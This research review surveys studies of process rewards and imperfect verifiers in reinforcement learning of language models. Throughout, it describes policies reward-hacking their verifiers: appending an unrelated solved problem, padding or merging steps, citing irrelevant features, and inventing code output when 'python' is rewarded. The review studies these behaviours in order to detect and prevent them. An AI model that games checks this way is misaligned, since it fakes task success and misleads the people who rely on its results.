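A more capable verifier does not remove the problem if the policy can exploit the reward formula. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against verifiers that judge each step in writing and then give a verdict on the whole solution. They tried several ways of turning these judgements into a reward.

| Reward design | What the policy learned | Remedy |
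|---|---|---|
| The verdict alone, with no rules about format | To append a different problem that it could solve | One answer only, with nothing after it |
| 40% share of correct steps, 60% verdict | To split simple operations into many steps | Leave out the share of correct steps |
| Credit and blame only for steps whose judgement matches the result | To write ever more steps | Step penalties |
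| Step rewards divided by the number of steps | To put the whole solution in one step | Step penalties |

In one example of an appended solution, the problem asked how many minutes a walk takes. The policy answered 2.5, its value for the walking speed, when the correct answer was 204. It then correctly multiplied a matrix by −½, which was not part of the problem, and the verifier gave the response a perfect score. With both step-level verifiers, training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on real tests fell to nearly zero. A verifier that gave only a final verdict also failed, but not until about training step 400, so checking individual reasoning steps did not prevent the failure here.

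The second design shows how padding pays. If n is the number of steps, k the number judged correct, and y the verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the reward is:

R = 0.4 × (k / n) + 0.6 × y

Suppose a chain fails the verdict but four of its five steps are correct. It earns 0.32. If the policy adds 15 trivial correct steps, 19 of 20 are correct and the chain earns 0.38. In a group where every chain fails, the rewards differ only because of the share of correct steps, and GRPO scales that small difference up.

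Rahman and colleagues describe a number theory problem that the policy solved in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Both solutions reached the right answer, 70, but the longer one used separate steps for remarks such as the meaning of the notation. This exploit can work without any false steps, but this design had the lowest test accuracy of the four they compared after adding format rules.

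To be more careful, the third design withheld credit from steps judged wrong in a chain that did well, and blame from steps judged right in a chain that did badly. But the verifier missed more errors as chains grew longer. Under the design's formula, a long failed chain with few detected errors receives almost no blame, so the policy could avoid blame for failures by writing longer chains. The design still gave the best test results of the four, presumably with step penalties in place, so step scores were useful once the policy could not exploit the number of steps.

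Dividing by the number of steps created the opposite incentive. A correct step in a four-step chain earns ¼, but a single step containing the whole solution can earn 1. The verifier still broke that single step into parts and usually judged the first part correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

These exploits are possible because the policy decides where one step ends and the next begins. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes the same weakness in a method that recognises steps by the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and reports that shortening the rewarded part of the chain only partly fixed it.

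The number of steps can also fall for reasons other than an exploit. In *ExpRL* (2026), most responses contained one marked step or none after training with process rewards. A run that did not clip long responses kept a much wider range of step counts, so *ExpRL* attributes most of the collapse to clipping. That run also used a different version of the model, so the explanation is plausible but not certain.

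### Small policies, hard problems and PRM-only rewards

The results in *Reward Under Attack* come from an unfavourable setting. The policy was small, the problems were very hard, and no part of the reward depended on the answer. A model that solves one problem in 30 seldom writes a correct chain for the PRM to score higher, so most updates are based on comparisons between wrong chains. A better policy or easier problems might have given a different result.

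Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) provide a partial check in *VeriGate*. They trained the same 1.5B policy with the same Qwen PRM, but on the easier MATH problems, and also trained a 7B policy from the same family. Their PRM-only reward was the product of the step scores. The table shows accuracy on the MATH-500 test set.

| Policy | Outcome reward only | PRM reward only | Outcome reward, with the PRM as a fallback |
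|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 39.8% | 14.2% | 41.6% |
| 7B | 61.7% | 61.0% | 62.3% |

The small policy did badly with the PRM alone even on these problems, so very hard questions are not necessary for the failure. But the larger policy lost almost nothing. A stronger policy may write enough good chains that training reinforces those first, or the run may have ended before the policy found an exploit. The second explanation is plausible because the run by Cheng and colleagues did not fail until step 270.

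A reward from a verifier alone can also work well. Rahman and colleagues used only the verifier's verdict and enforced the format rules, and their policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests. The same policy trained on true answers averaged 43.9%. The verifier helped much only when it wrote out its reasons; a version that judged the steps without explanation reached 44.1%.

Anyone who read the chains could see all of these failures, whether wrong algebra, a solution to another problem, padding, or no solution. None of the experiments gave the policy a leaked answer or tested whether its answers depended on its written steps. They show that unsound or empty steps can pass a verifier, but not that training against one leads a policy to hide the basis of its answers.

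### Combining PRMs with outcome rewards

Defenders of PRMs can reply that a PRM doesn't have to be the only reward. If the reward also depends on the final answer, a response of "Thank you." earns nothing, and the PRM can then distinguish between responses that an outcome reward would score the same.

Cheng and colleagues tested this with about 8,000 problems. Their combined reward used the PRM on every problem and the true answer on only a tenth of them, while the outcome-only reward used the true answer on all of them. The table gives average accuracy over five tests.

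| Base model | Before training | Outcome only | PRM only | PRM plus 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The paper lists an average of 49.3% for the PRM-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five scores beside it average 48.3%. The combined reward came out ahead for every model, and it used far fewer known answers. Almost all of the five-point gain behind the headline figure of 53.3% comes from one test, on which accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%, while the gain on the other four averages about 0.6 points. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing, since accuracy rose on four tests and was unchanged on the fifth.

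These scores come from the best checkpoint, or saved version, of each run. This makes the PRM-only runs look more successful than they were, because they later failed. Choosing a checkpoint from before the failure requires measuring accuracy on problems with known answers.

Training could still collapse when outcome rewards were combined with process rewards. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, a combined run on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365. A few steps earlier, the policy had begun to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. These responses earned the outcome reward, and the PRM's training data had contained nothing like them. The researchers tried giving no reward to responses that a program flagged as repetitive, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the program missed.

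Agrawal and colleagues restrict the PRM more tightly. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, they use only the outcome reward, so the PRM never overrides a known difference in correctness. If every answer is wrong, GRPO would normally have nothing to learn from, so they use the PRM's step scores instead. Such groups are common. Before training, the 1.5B policy got no right answer on 45.6% of the MATH problems.

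The restriction provides most of the protection. When the researchers applied it to the simple product of step scores, the small policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 14.2% to 39.6%. Their full method, which credits each step with the sum of its own score and the later ones, reached 41.6%. Without the restriction, summing gave 34.0%, so it did much less damage here than multiplying, although it had ruined training for Cheng and colleagues. The two teams used different PRMs and normalised the scores differently, so neither result shows that one rule is safest in general.

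Adding the PRM improved average performance modestly. *VeriGate* reports improvements over outcome-only training of about 20% for the small policy and 12% for the larger one, but these are averages of relative gains. The average gains over six tests are about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points.

Another way to limit the PRM is to reward good reasoning only when the result is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that judge which of two responses is better. A model can guess the right verdict half the time, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro often paired a correct verdict with a flawed critique. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and at least 1 for a right one, with a bonus if the critique resembles a human expert's. A good critique therefore earns nothing when the verdict is wrong, whereas the 40% share in *ScalePRM* rewarded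 failed chains for their correct steps. Both models trained this way did better than with outcome rewards alone. The task is not mathematics, but the same form of reward could apply to any problem with a known answer.

Even with a combined reward, training may raise the PRM's scores without improving the reasoning. To check, Agrawal and colleagues used a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, as a held-out verifier, which evaluates a model but isn't used to train it. They compared policies on problems that were still unsolved after ordinary training.

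| Training reward | Qwen PRM, used in training | Math-Shepherd, held out | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM only | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| Outcome reward, with the PRM as a fallback | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The PRM-only policy got high scores from the verifier it was trained against but from almost no other evaluator, which is good evidence of reward hacking. The evidence that the other policy reasons better is weaker, because that policy got no more answers right and Math-Shepherd also misses some kinds of errors. Settling the question would require knowing the true quality of each chain. This is normally unavailable, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies tasks where a program can compute it exactly.

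## What happens when the true process reward can be computed exactly

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* trains language models to explain the decisions of access rules, such as whether an AI agent may send an email. A program can work out which facts each decision depended on, so it can score each explanation exactly. The researchers rewarded models with flawed versions of this score and used the exact score to track how the explanations changed.

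### Scoring an explanation against the rules

A gate is an ordered list of access rules. It takes ten features of a request and returns "allow" or "block" according to the first rule that matches. The features include the tool, the data, the destination, and the user's role and past violations. Each feature has only a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, or contexts, and a program can run the gate on all of them.

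A set of features is *sufficient* if their values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features have. A sufficient set is a *minimal sufficient reason* if dropping any feature would lose that guarantee. Suppose a gate blocks interns who are not logged in from sending data to public websites, and allows everything else. When it blocks a request, the only minimal sufficient reason consists of the role, the login and the destination. When it allows a request from a logged-in manager to a public website, the role alone is sufficient and so is the login alone, so there are two minimal sufficient reasons.

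The model receives the context, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences of explanation. A program finds the features that the explanation cites by matching phrases, then computes two quantities:

- Causal precision (P) is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
- Causal recall (R) is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason gives the highest share.

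The exact reward is the F1 score of the two, less penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision:

r* = 2PR / (P + R) − penalties

Late in one training run, a model explained a blocked email by citing eight features, including the user's past violations and two kinds of sensitive data. Only three of the eight mattered. Precision was 3/8 = 0.375 and recall was 1, so F1 was 0.75/1.375, or about 0.55. A verifier that checked only for sufficiency gave the explanation the maximum score, because adding five irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient.

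This reward measures faithfulness to the gate's reasons, not to the model's own computation. The gate makes the decision and the prompt states it, so the model has no decision of its own to explain. The experiment can therefore show how a flawed process reward affects training, but not whether a model discloses the basis of its own answers. The reward is exact only in that it involves no estimation once the program has identified the cited features. The researchers checked that program against a language model, not human readers.

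### Flawed verifiers and the audit before training

The researchers built seven kinds of flawed verifier, each of which changes one part of the exact reward.

| Verifier | How it scores an explanation |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons |
| Sufficiency | Measures how nearly the cited features guarantee the decision |
| Recall-only | Uses causal recall without precision |
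| Extraction noise | Randomly switches features between cited and not cited, then applies the exact formula |
| Coarse taxonomy | Treats related features, such as different kinds of sensitive data, as the same |
| Stale rules | Applies the exact formula to a gate with one rule missing |
| LLM judge | Uses Claude Haiku to identify the cited features, then applies the exact formula |

Before training a model against a verifier, the researchers can audit it on texts whose citations they control. Some texts cite exactly the right features, and others cite half of the right ones, every feature, or only irrelevant ones. The main measure is the *selection error*, the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two texts whose true rewards differ. A tie counts as half an error.

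For example, suppose three of the ten features decide a case.

| Text cites | True reward | Recall-only score |
|---|---|---|
| A: exactly the three | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: two of the three | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| C: all ten | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The recall-only verifier correctly ranks A above B, ties A with C, and wrongly ranks C above B. A tie counts as half an error, so the verifier makes 1.5 errors in three pairs, a selection error of 0.5. The audit also records whether a verifier's scores are above the true reward on average (*optimistic*) or below it (*pessimistic*). The recall-only verifier is optimistic by about 0.13.

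In the audit on a fixed gate, the outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. The sufficiency verifier's selection error was 0.208. Deleting one important rule from the gate changed 10% of its decisions but gave a selection error of only 0.042. A verifier can therefore get many decisions wrong and still rank explanations well.

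### What the models learned

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, which the researchers had already fine-tuned on example explanations. They trained it on 12 gates for 150 steps with group-relative advantages, skipping any step where all eight explanations in the group had the same reward. They then tested it on 96 contexts from four other gates. The model's true reward before this training was 0.731.

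The selection errors below come from a second audit, which used gates sampled from the training distribution. If a cell has two values, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Training reward | Selection error | Direction of error | Steps with a signal | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 93%, 84% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | Optimistic | 55%, 66% | 0.667, 0.639 |
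| Recall-only | 0.193 | Optimistic | 50% | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | Optimistic | 9% | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | 0.080 | Pessimistic | 100% | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | 0.192 | Pessimistic | 100%, 100% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | 0.351 | Pessimistic | 100% | 0.641 |
| Stale rules | 0.066 | Pessimistic | 89%, 97% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse taxonomy | 0.036 | Optimistic | 94%, 92% | 0.844, 0.806 |
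| LLM judge | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 83% | 0.865 |

Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to an average of 0.871 on gates the model had not seen, so the model could learn the task when the reward was right. But the two exact-reward runs differ by 0.067, which means that small differences between rows of the table mean little.

In the first sufficiency run, true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the sufficiency verifier's score reached 0.940. The model had learned to pad its explanations with more features. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, while the exact-reward runs ended below four. The explanations also became shorter, so a length limit would not have caught the padding. Training against the recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour, with a verifier score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692. A padded explanation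 can be accurate about the request, but it presents irrelevant facts as reasons and leaves the reader to work out which ones mattered.

With the outcome-only reward, every response in a group received the same score in 137 of 150 groups, so those groups gave no learning signal. The model could earn full marks by repeating the decision in its prompt, which made the outcome reward much easier to saturate than in mathematics, where the model has to find the answer. True reward ended at 0.714, within measurement error of its starting value.

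Switching each of ten features with a probability of 15% changes the reading of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, of explanations, which is much more disruptive than giving 15% of answers the wrong verdict. The final scores in this experiment do not support the researchers' view that this effect, which they call dilution, is milder than hacking. With 30% noise, true reward ended at 0.641, about the same as in the worse sufficiency run. However, the noisy verifier's own score ended at only 0.456, which would have given developers a warning that the sufficiency verifier did not.

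The noise results also depend on the optimiser settings. In an earlier setup with smaller groups, a higher learning rate and no cap on the size of updates, the model trained with 15% noise collapsed to a true reward of 0.083. One run with the exact reward fell to 0.401 in the same setup. These figures come from only eight test contexts, but the drops are too large to be explained by measurement error.

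**Errors that preserve rankings.** The stale-rules verifier gave scores far below the true reward, yet the models trained on it ended up performing as well as those trained on the exact reward. Group-relative training compares explanations of the same decision, so lowering all their scores by the same amount has no effect. The coarse taxonomy also did little harm, although its second run fell slightly outside the range the researchers had set for a harmless result.

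The researchers had expected the LLM judge to lead to hacking because it gave the initial model's explanations an average of 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. The audit instead found little ranking error and classed the judge as slightly pessimistic. Training did no measurable harm, and the model ended at 0.865. This was a single run, and the judge only identified cited features, while the exact formula computed the rest of the score. A judge that assigned the whole score could behave differently. The two measurements conflict, which shows that the direction of a verifier's error can depend on which texts it scores.

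### Predicting the damage

The researchers define damage as 0.871, the average for the exact-reward runs, minus a run's final true reward. It includes improvement that the model missed as well as any decline. In the first sufficiency run, damage was 0.204, of which 0.140 was missed improvement and 0.064 was decline. They fitted this relation:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error from the second audit and u is the share of steps with a learning signal. The coefficient β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The relation gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207 for the first sufficiency run, very close to the actual damage. It gives 0.071 for the outcome-only run, less than half the actual 0.158.

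The researchers fitted the relation after these runs, using six optimistic and seven pessimistic runs. They report R² values of 0.94 and 0.90, measured against a prediction of zero damage. The values are 0.72 and 0.78 when measured against the average damage, which is the usual baseline.

They conclude from the two coefficients that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage per unit of ranking error that reaches the model. But verifiers with similar selection errors did almost the same total damage over 150 steps. The damage was 0.204 and 0.232 in the two sufficiency runs and 0.193 and 0.223 in the two runs with 15% noise, even though each update from the sufficiency verifier did more harm. Optimistic verifiers have the steeper slope because many of their steps carried no signal. Refitting the same 13 runs without u reverses the order, with slopes of 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and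 0.76 for pessimistic ones.

### What replicated

The researchers rebuilt the experiment in different software and tried eight more configurations, including three with another model, Phi-3.5-mini. They recorded their predictions in advance. Of the 16 predictions they could score, nine held, six failed and one held only within measurement error.

The direction of the main result replicated. Training on the sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten new runs, and more than two standard errors of damage in seven. In every run, the models also cited more features than their controls. Models trained only on outcomes again lost most of their steps, although one lost about as much true reward as the sufficiency run beside it. The stale-rules and coarse-taxonomy verifiers again did little or no harm.

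The new runs are also better evidence that optimistic errors are worse than noise. With similar selection errors, sufficiency reduced performance by 0.083 and 0.093 across two seeds and recall-only reduced it by 0.122, while 15% noise reduced it by 0.018 and 0.012. The standard errors are about 0.03, so the difference between sufficiency and noise is suggestive, and the difference between recall-only and noise is clearer.

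The size of the damage did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 for sufficiency, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The fitted slopes also fell, to 0.565 for optimistic verifiers and 0.175 for pessimistic ones. Their ratio was 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The researchers therefore claim the sign and the ordering but not the coefficients.

Three changes to the setup did not explain the smaller effect. Making the trainable part of the model about five times larger changed the damage from 0.084 to 0.083. Storing that part at higher numerical precision gave 0.076. Compressing the base model to four bits, as in the original experiment, gave 0.034, although the original result suggested the damage would increase.

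Longer initial fine-tuning of Phi-3.5-mini raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. The researchers take this as evidence that a model needs a certain level of competence before it can exploit the verifier, but the uncertainties are large enough that chance could explain the difference.

Results on real access rules show a weakness in the exact reward. The researchers converted 14 public rule sets and tested their trained models on five of them. The model trained on the sufficiency verifier still cited almost every feature, yet it had the highest average F1 of the six models (0.779), though the uncertainty intervals overlap. Padding lowers F1 only slightly when a rule set has few features. If three of four features matter, citing all four gives an F1 of 0.86, while citing only two of those three gives 0.80.

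The evidence is limited. The paper is a preprint, and no model larger than about four billion parameters was trained, because an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit in memory. In the original experiment, the results for outcome-only, recall-only, LLM-judge, 5% noise and 30% noise each come from a single run.

### Which errors a model can learn to exploit

Other studies help explain why some verifier errors do much more harm than others. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and inverted all the test results for randomly chosen groups of programs. With 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from normal training, although the 95% interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

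Inverting a group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is:

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At 20% noise, the average signal therefore still points in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength. Noise that affected programs or tests individually did more harm, because it changed the ranking within a group. Even at 10%, this noise lowered the best scores to 0.864 and 0.854, compared with 0.900 without noise.

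Errors that depend on what the model writes can be far more damaging. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added specific errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. The table shows the share of correct answers after training.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
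| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When "Certainly" earned a reward, the models put it at the start and kept doing the arithmetic. Soon the verifier accepted nearly everything and the models stopped improving. When "python" earned a reward, they wrote code they could not run and invented its output. To predict which trigger words would be destructive, Egashira and colleagues computed each trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage of responses containing the trigger when a perfect verifier scores them. Common triggers with a negative value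 led to collapse, while those with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value usually faded, because correct responses seldom contained them.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that a verifier's initial error rate does not determine the outcome. In one test, they halved the range of wrong answers the verifier accepted by limiting it to one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial error rate but worsened the results, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the models learned to guess consistently high or low.

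*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* offers selection error as a better predictor. The studies agree on much, since errors that reward bad responses tend to do more harm in both. But selection error alone cannot explain the results on arithmetic. For a right-or-wrong verifier with independent random errors, it is:

selection error = (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2

A verifier that accepts a random half of wrong answers therefore has a selection error of 0.25 and is optimistic. Its error is larger than the sufficiency verifier's 0.209, yet Qwen3-1.7B lost only 3.4 percentage points with it. A model cannot learn to exploit random acceptance the way it can learn to pad its explanations.

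An audit can also miss a flaw. If none of the audited texts contained the word "python", a verifier that rewarded this word could have a selection error of zero. The researchers found the sufficiency verifier's flaw because they had included padded texts in its audit. A flaw that an audit finds may still be harmless for a particular model. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against the "python" verifier, and the model learned normally because it never wrote the word.

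Flaws in real verifiers can be hard to exploit too. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on a standard set of problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with these tests than with a much larger set of tests. On new problems, the models trained with the larger set did only 0.20 points better, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow during training. Zhang had also sampled programs from the untrained model to find which problems had tests that accepted wrong programs. This predicted well where false rewards would occur, but not how much damage they would do. Each wrong program exploits gaps in the tests for one problem, so there is probably no general trick for the model to learn. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so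 larger models or longer training could give a different result.

A language-model judge's agreement with a better judge is also an imperfect guide to how well it will work in training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical questions with several judges. GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained on its scores reached 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on Grok 4.20's scores. The judges marked individual criteria, and Plesner and colleagues note that agreement on these does not show whether competing responses receive the right relative scores. Selection error measures this more directly, but the researchers did not test whether it would have ranked the judges better.

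*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that a model's ability to find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The review also suggests that audits on fixed texts may understate the problem, because training changes what the verifier has to score. The sufficiency runs fit this concern, since their verifier overrated the audit texts by 0.185 on average and the first trained model's explanations by 0.273.

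Without an exact reward, developers may be unable to see this. Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of a model's responses and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all responses are correct. Later it accepts 60%, but two fifths of those are wrong, so only 36% are correct. The reward has risen while correctness has fallen. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers cannot distinguish this from real progress using the training record alone. The record contains only prompts, responses, verifier scores and quantities derived from them, and it would be identical if every accepted response were correct. Detecting the errors requires information from outside the record, such as independent checks of accepted responses. In the sufficiency runs, anyone could have counted the extra citations, but recognising them as padding required knowing which features had decided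 each case.

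## Training on structural checks and on measures of faithfulness

Researchers have looked for better training targets than a PRM's score. Some reward what a checker can confirm in the text, such as whether each step follows from its premises or is supported by a document. Others reward a measured link between the reasoning chain and the model's behaviour. The evidence for either approach is stronger when the researchers tested the trained model with a measure they had not used in training.

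### Fine-tuning on chains that a solver accepts

Feng and colleagues used VeriCoT, their solver-based checker, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two stages. They first collected chains from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept those that passed both the solver and a language model's review of the premises, and trained the small model to imitate them. For questions where a chain had passed, they then sampled new chains and paired the ones that failed with passing ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, made the passing chain more probable relative to the failing one. VeriCoT checks every step, but both stages used only its result for the whole chain.

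| Training | BioASQ, chains that pass | BioASQ, right answers | ProofWriter, chains that pass | ProofWriter, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| Imitating random chains | 22.9% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 47.3% |
| Imitating chains that passed | 22.9% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| The same, followed by DPO | 26.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 51.8% |

Imitating chains that passed gave better answers than imitating random ones, but it did not make the model's own chains pass more often. Feng and colleagues attribute the better answers to the filter, since chains that pass are more likely to be correct. DPO, by contrast, raised the pass rate by 3.9 and 4.6 points, while accuracy changed by −0.3 and +0.7.

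On BioASQ, the share of chains that passed rose by 3.9 points, but the share that passed and had the right answer rose by 2.7. Chains with wrong answers therefore account for 1.2 points of the increase, or 31%, although only 21% of all the model's answers were wrong. On ProofWriter, nearly all the extra passes had right answers. The differences are small, but they suggest that training made a pass a slightly weaker sign of a right answer on the biomedical questions.

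Feng and colleagues also gave Claude the checker's error reports and asked it to revise the chains that had failed. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose by 0.6 and 1.4 points, much less than the pass rate did. It is evidently easier to make an argument pass the solver than to make its conclusion correct.

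These experiments measured success by VeriCoT's own pass rate and by answer accuracy, neither of which tests faithfulness.

### Rewarding steps that stay within the evidence

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a step faithful if the necessary documents support it, which is closer to validity than to faithfulness. Its training questions require facts from several documents and come with irrelevant documents mixed in. Some questions cannot be answered from the documents, and the model should decline to answer those.

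The reward for a whole response depends on the untrained model's record. If that model is right at rate x₀ and gives wrong answers at rate y₀, then:

- a right response earns +y₀
- declining an answerable question earns 0
- a wrong answer earns −x₀

On the MuSiQue dataset, Qwen2.5-7B started at 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong. With these rates, a right response gets a reward of 0.163 and a wrong answer gets a reward of −0.592. On an answerable question, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only if the guess has more than a 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.163) = 78% chance of being right.

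GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage for each chain. A step judge then multiplies each step's update by the factor below, which sets how much of the advantage that step receives.

| Chain's advantage | Supported step | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | α |
| Zero or negative | α | 1 |

The best setting was α = 0. Training then makes the supported steps of a correct chain more probable and the unsupported steps of an incorrect chain less probable, and leaves all other steps alone. The judge never reverses the direction of an update. An incorrect chain always has the lowest reward in its group, so it receives no credit for well-supported steps, as it could in *ScalePRM*.

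The table shows averages over three datasets for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Right responses | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO with an ordinary outcome reward | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with the new outcome reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with the step judge | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| FaithRL (both changes) | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The step judge alone lowered accuracy by five points. Combined with the new outcome reward, it halved the rate of wrong answers with almost no loss of accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.3% of questions correctly and 9.8% incorrectly with FaithRL, compared with 80.7% and 16.1% with ordinary GRPO.

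During Qwen's training, the share of supported steps, which the step judge rewards, rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. It hardly changed under ordinary GRPO. Gui and colleagues also tested the model on mathematics problems from outside its training data, using a language model to compare each sentence with a reference solution. In this test, the share of supported steps was 6.5 points higher, which is better evidence of a general improvement because both the problems and the check were new.

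Both checks examine only the text, so neither tests faithfulness. The step check also fails to catch steps that use no evidence. Its formula tests whether a step uses anything outside the necessary evidence, so these steps count as supported.

### Rewarding plans, citations and support

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, train models on similar questions with a method called CRAFT. The model must write a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and an answer. It can earn up to one point for each of the following:

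- **Format:** all the parts are present and in order.
- **Citations:** the list matches the necessary documents exactly. A partial match earns half a point.
- **Answer:** it matches the reference.
- **Judge:** another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, makes four yes-or-no checks, and the reward is their average. It checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, stays within the listed documents, supports the answer and makes claims that the cited documents support.

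A well-formatted chain with perfect citations can therefore earn three of the four points even if its answer is wrong. In practice, accuracy rose along with the other rewards. The table lists the 7B model's accuracy first and the share of its chains the judge accepted second.

| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8%, 58.5% | 56.5%, 83.3% | 57.9%, 76.9% |
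| All rewards except the judge | 51.5%, 82.0% | 62.5%, 94.8% | 76.5%, 94.7% |
| All rewards | 53.1%, 83.9% | 64.1%, 96.3% | 78.2%, 96.8% |

The judge model that supplied the training reward also judged the test, where it gave an overall verdict instead of an average of its checks. The judge was held out of training for the policy in the middle row, yet that policy achieved about nine tenths of the full increase in the judge's acceptance rate. Rewards for format, citations and answers were therefore enough to produce most of the increase.

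Human annotators also checked 500 MuSiQue chains from the fully trained model. They found that the documents supported the claims in 78.4% of the chains, compared with the judge's figure of 80.0%, so training had not led the judge to overrate the chains by much. But the judge accepted 25 of the 108 chains that the annotators rejected on this point. Longer training could make such chains more common.

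Liu and colleagues state that their measure of faithfulness applies to the written chain, and they do not claim that it recovers the model's internal computation. One of their comparisons suggests that this distinction matters. A model trained to write only an answer got 50.0% right on MuSiQue, three points below the model that also wrote out its reasoning. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the gap was 18 points. The models were trained separately, so the comparison does not show what either relied on, but it suggests that many of the MuSiQue answers did not require a written argument, however well the documents supported it.

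### Rewarding dependence on the chain

To reward faithfulness itself, training needs information about how the model behaves when something changes. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this with an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13% of the time. They trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO and this reward:

r = [1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

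Here dep is 1 if the model decides differently when its reasoning is cut off partway, and 0 otherwise. The reward is 0 for a wrong decision, 1 for a correct one, and 1.3 for a correct one that depended on the rest of the chain.

Interrupting the reasoning removes content, but it also disrupts the format in which the model normally makes its decisions. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. An interruption can push the model back towards speaking at those moments, whatever the missing text contained. A policy could therefore earn the bonus even if its decisions depended on the presence of a reasoning span but not on its content.

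Mendi and Bent's evaluation included the content control that their reward lacked. For the untrained model, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of matching length changed 40.3%. The 12.6-point difference measures how much more the real first half preserved the decision than filler did.

| Training | Dependence on content |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
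| Accuracy reward, three runs | 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points |
| Accuracy reward with the dependence bonus, three runs | 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points |

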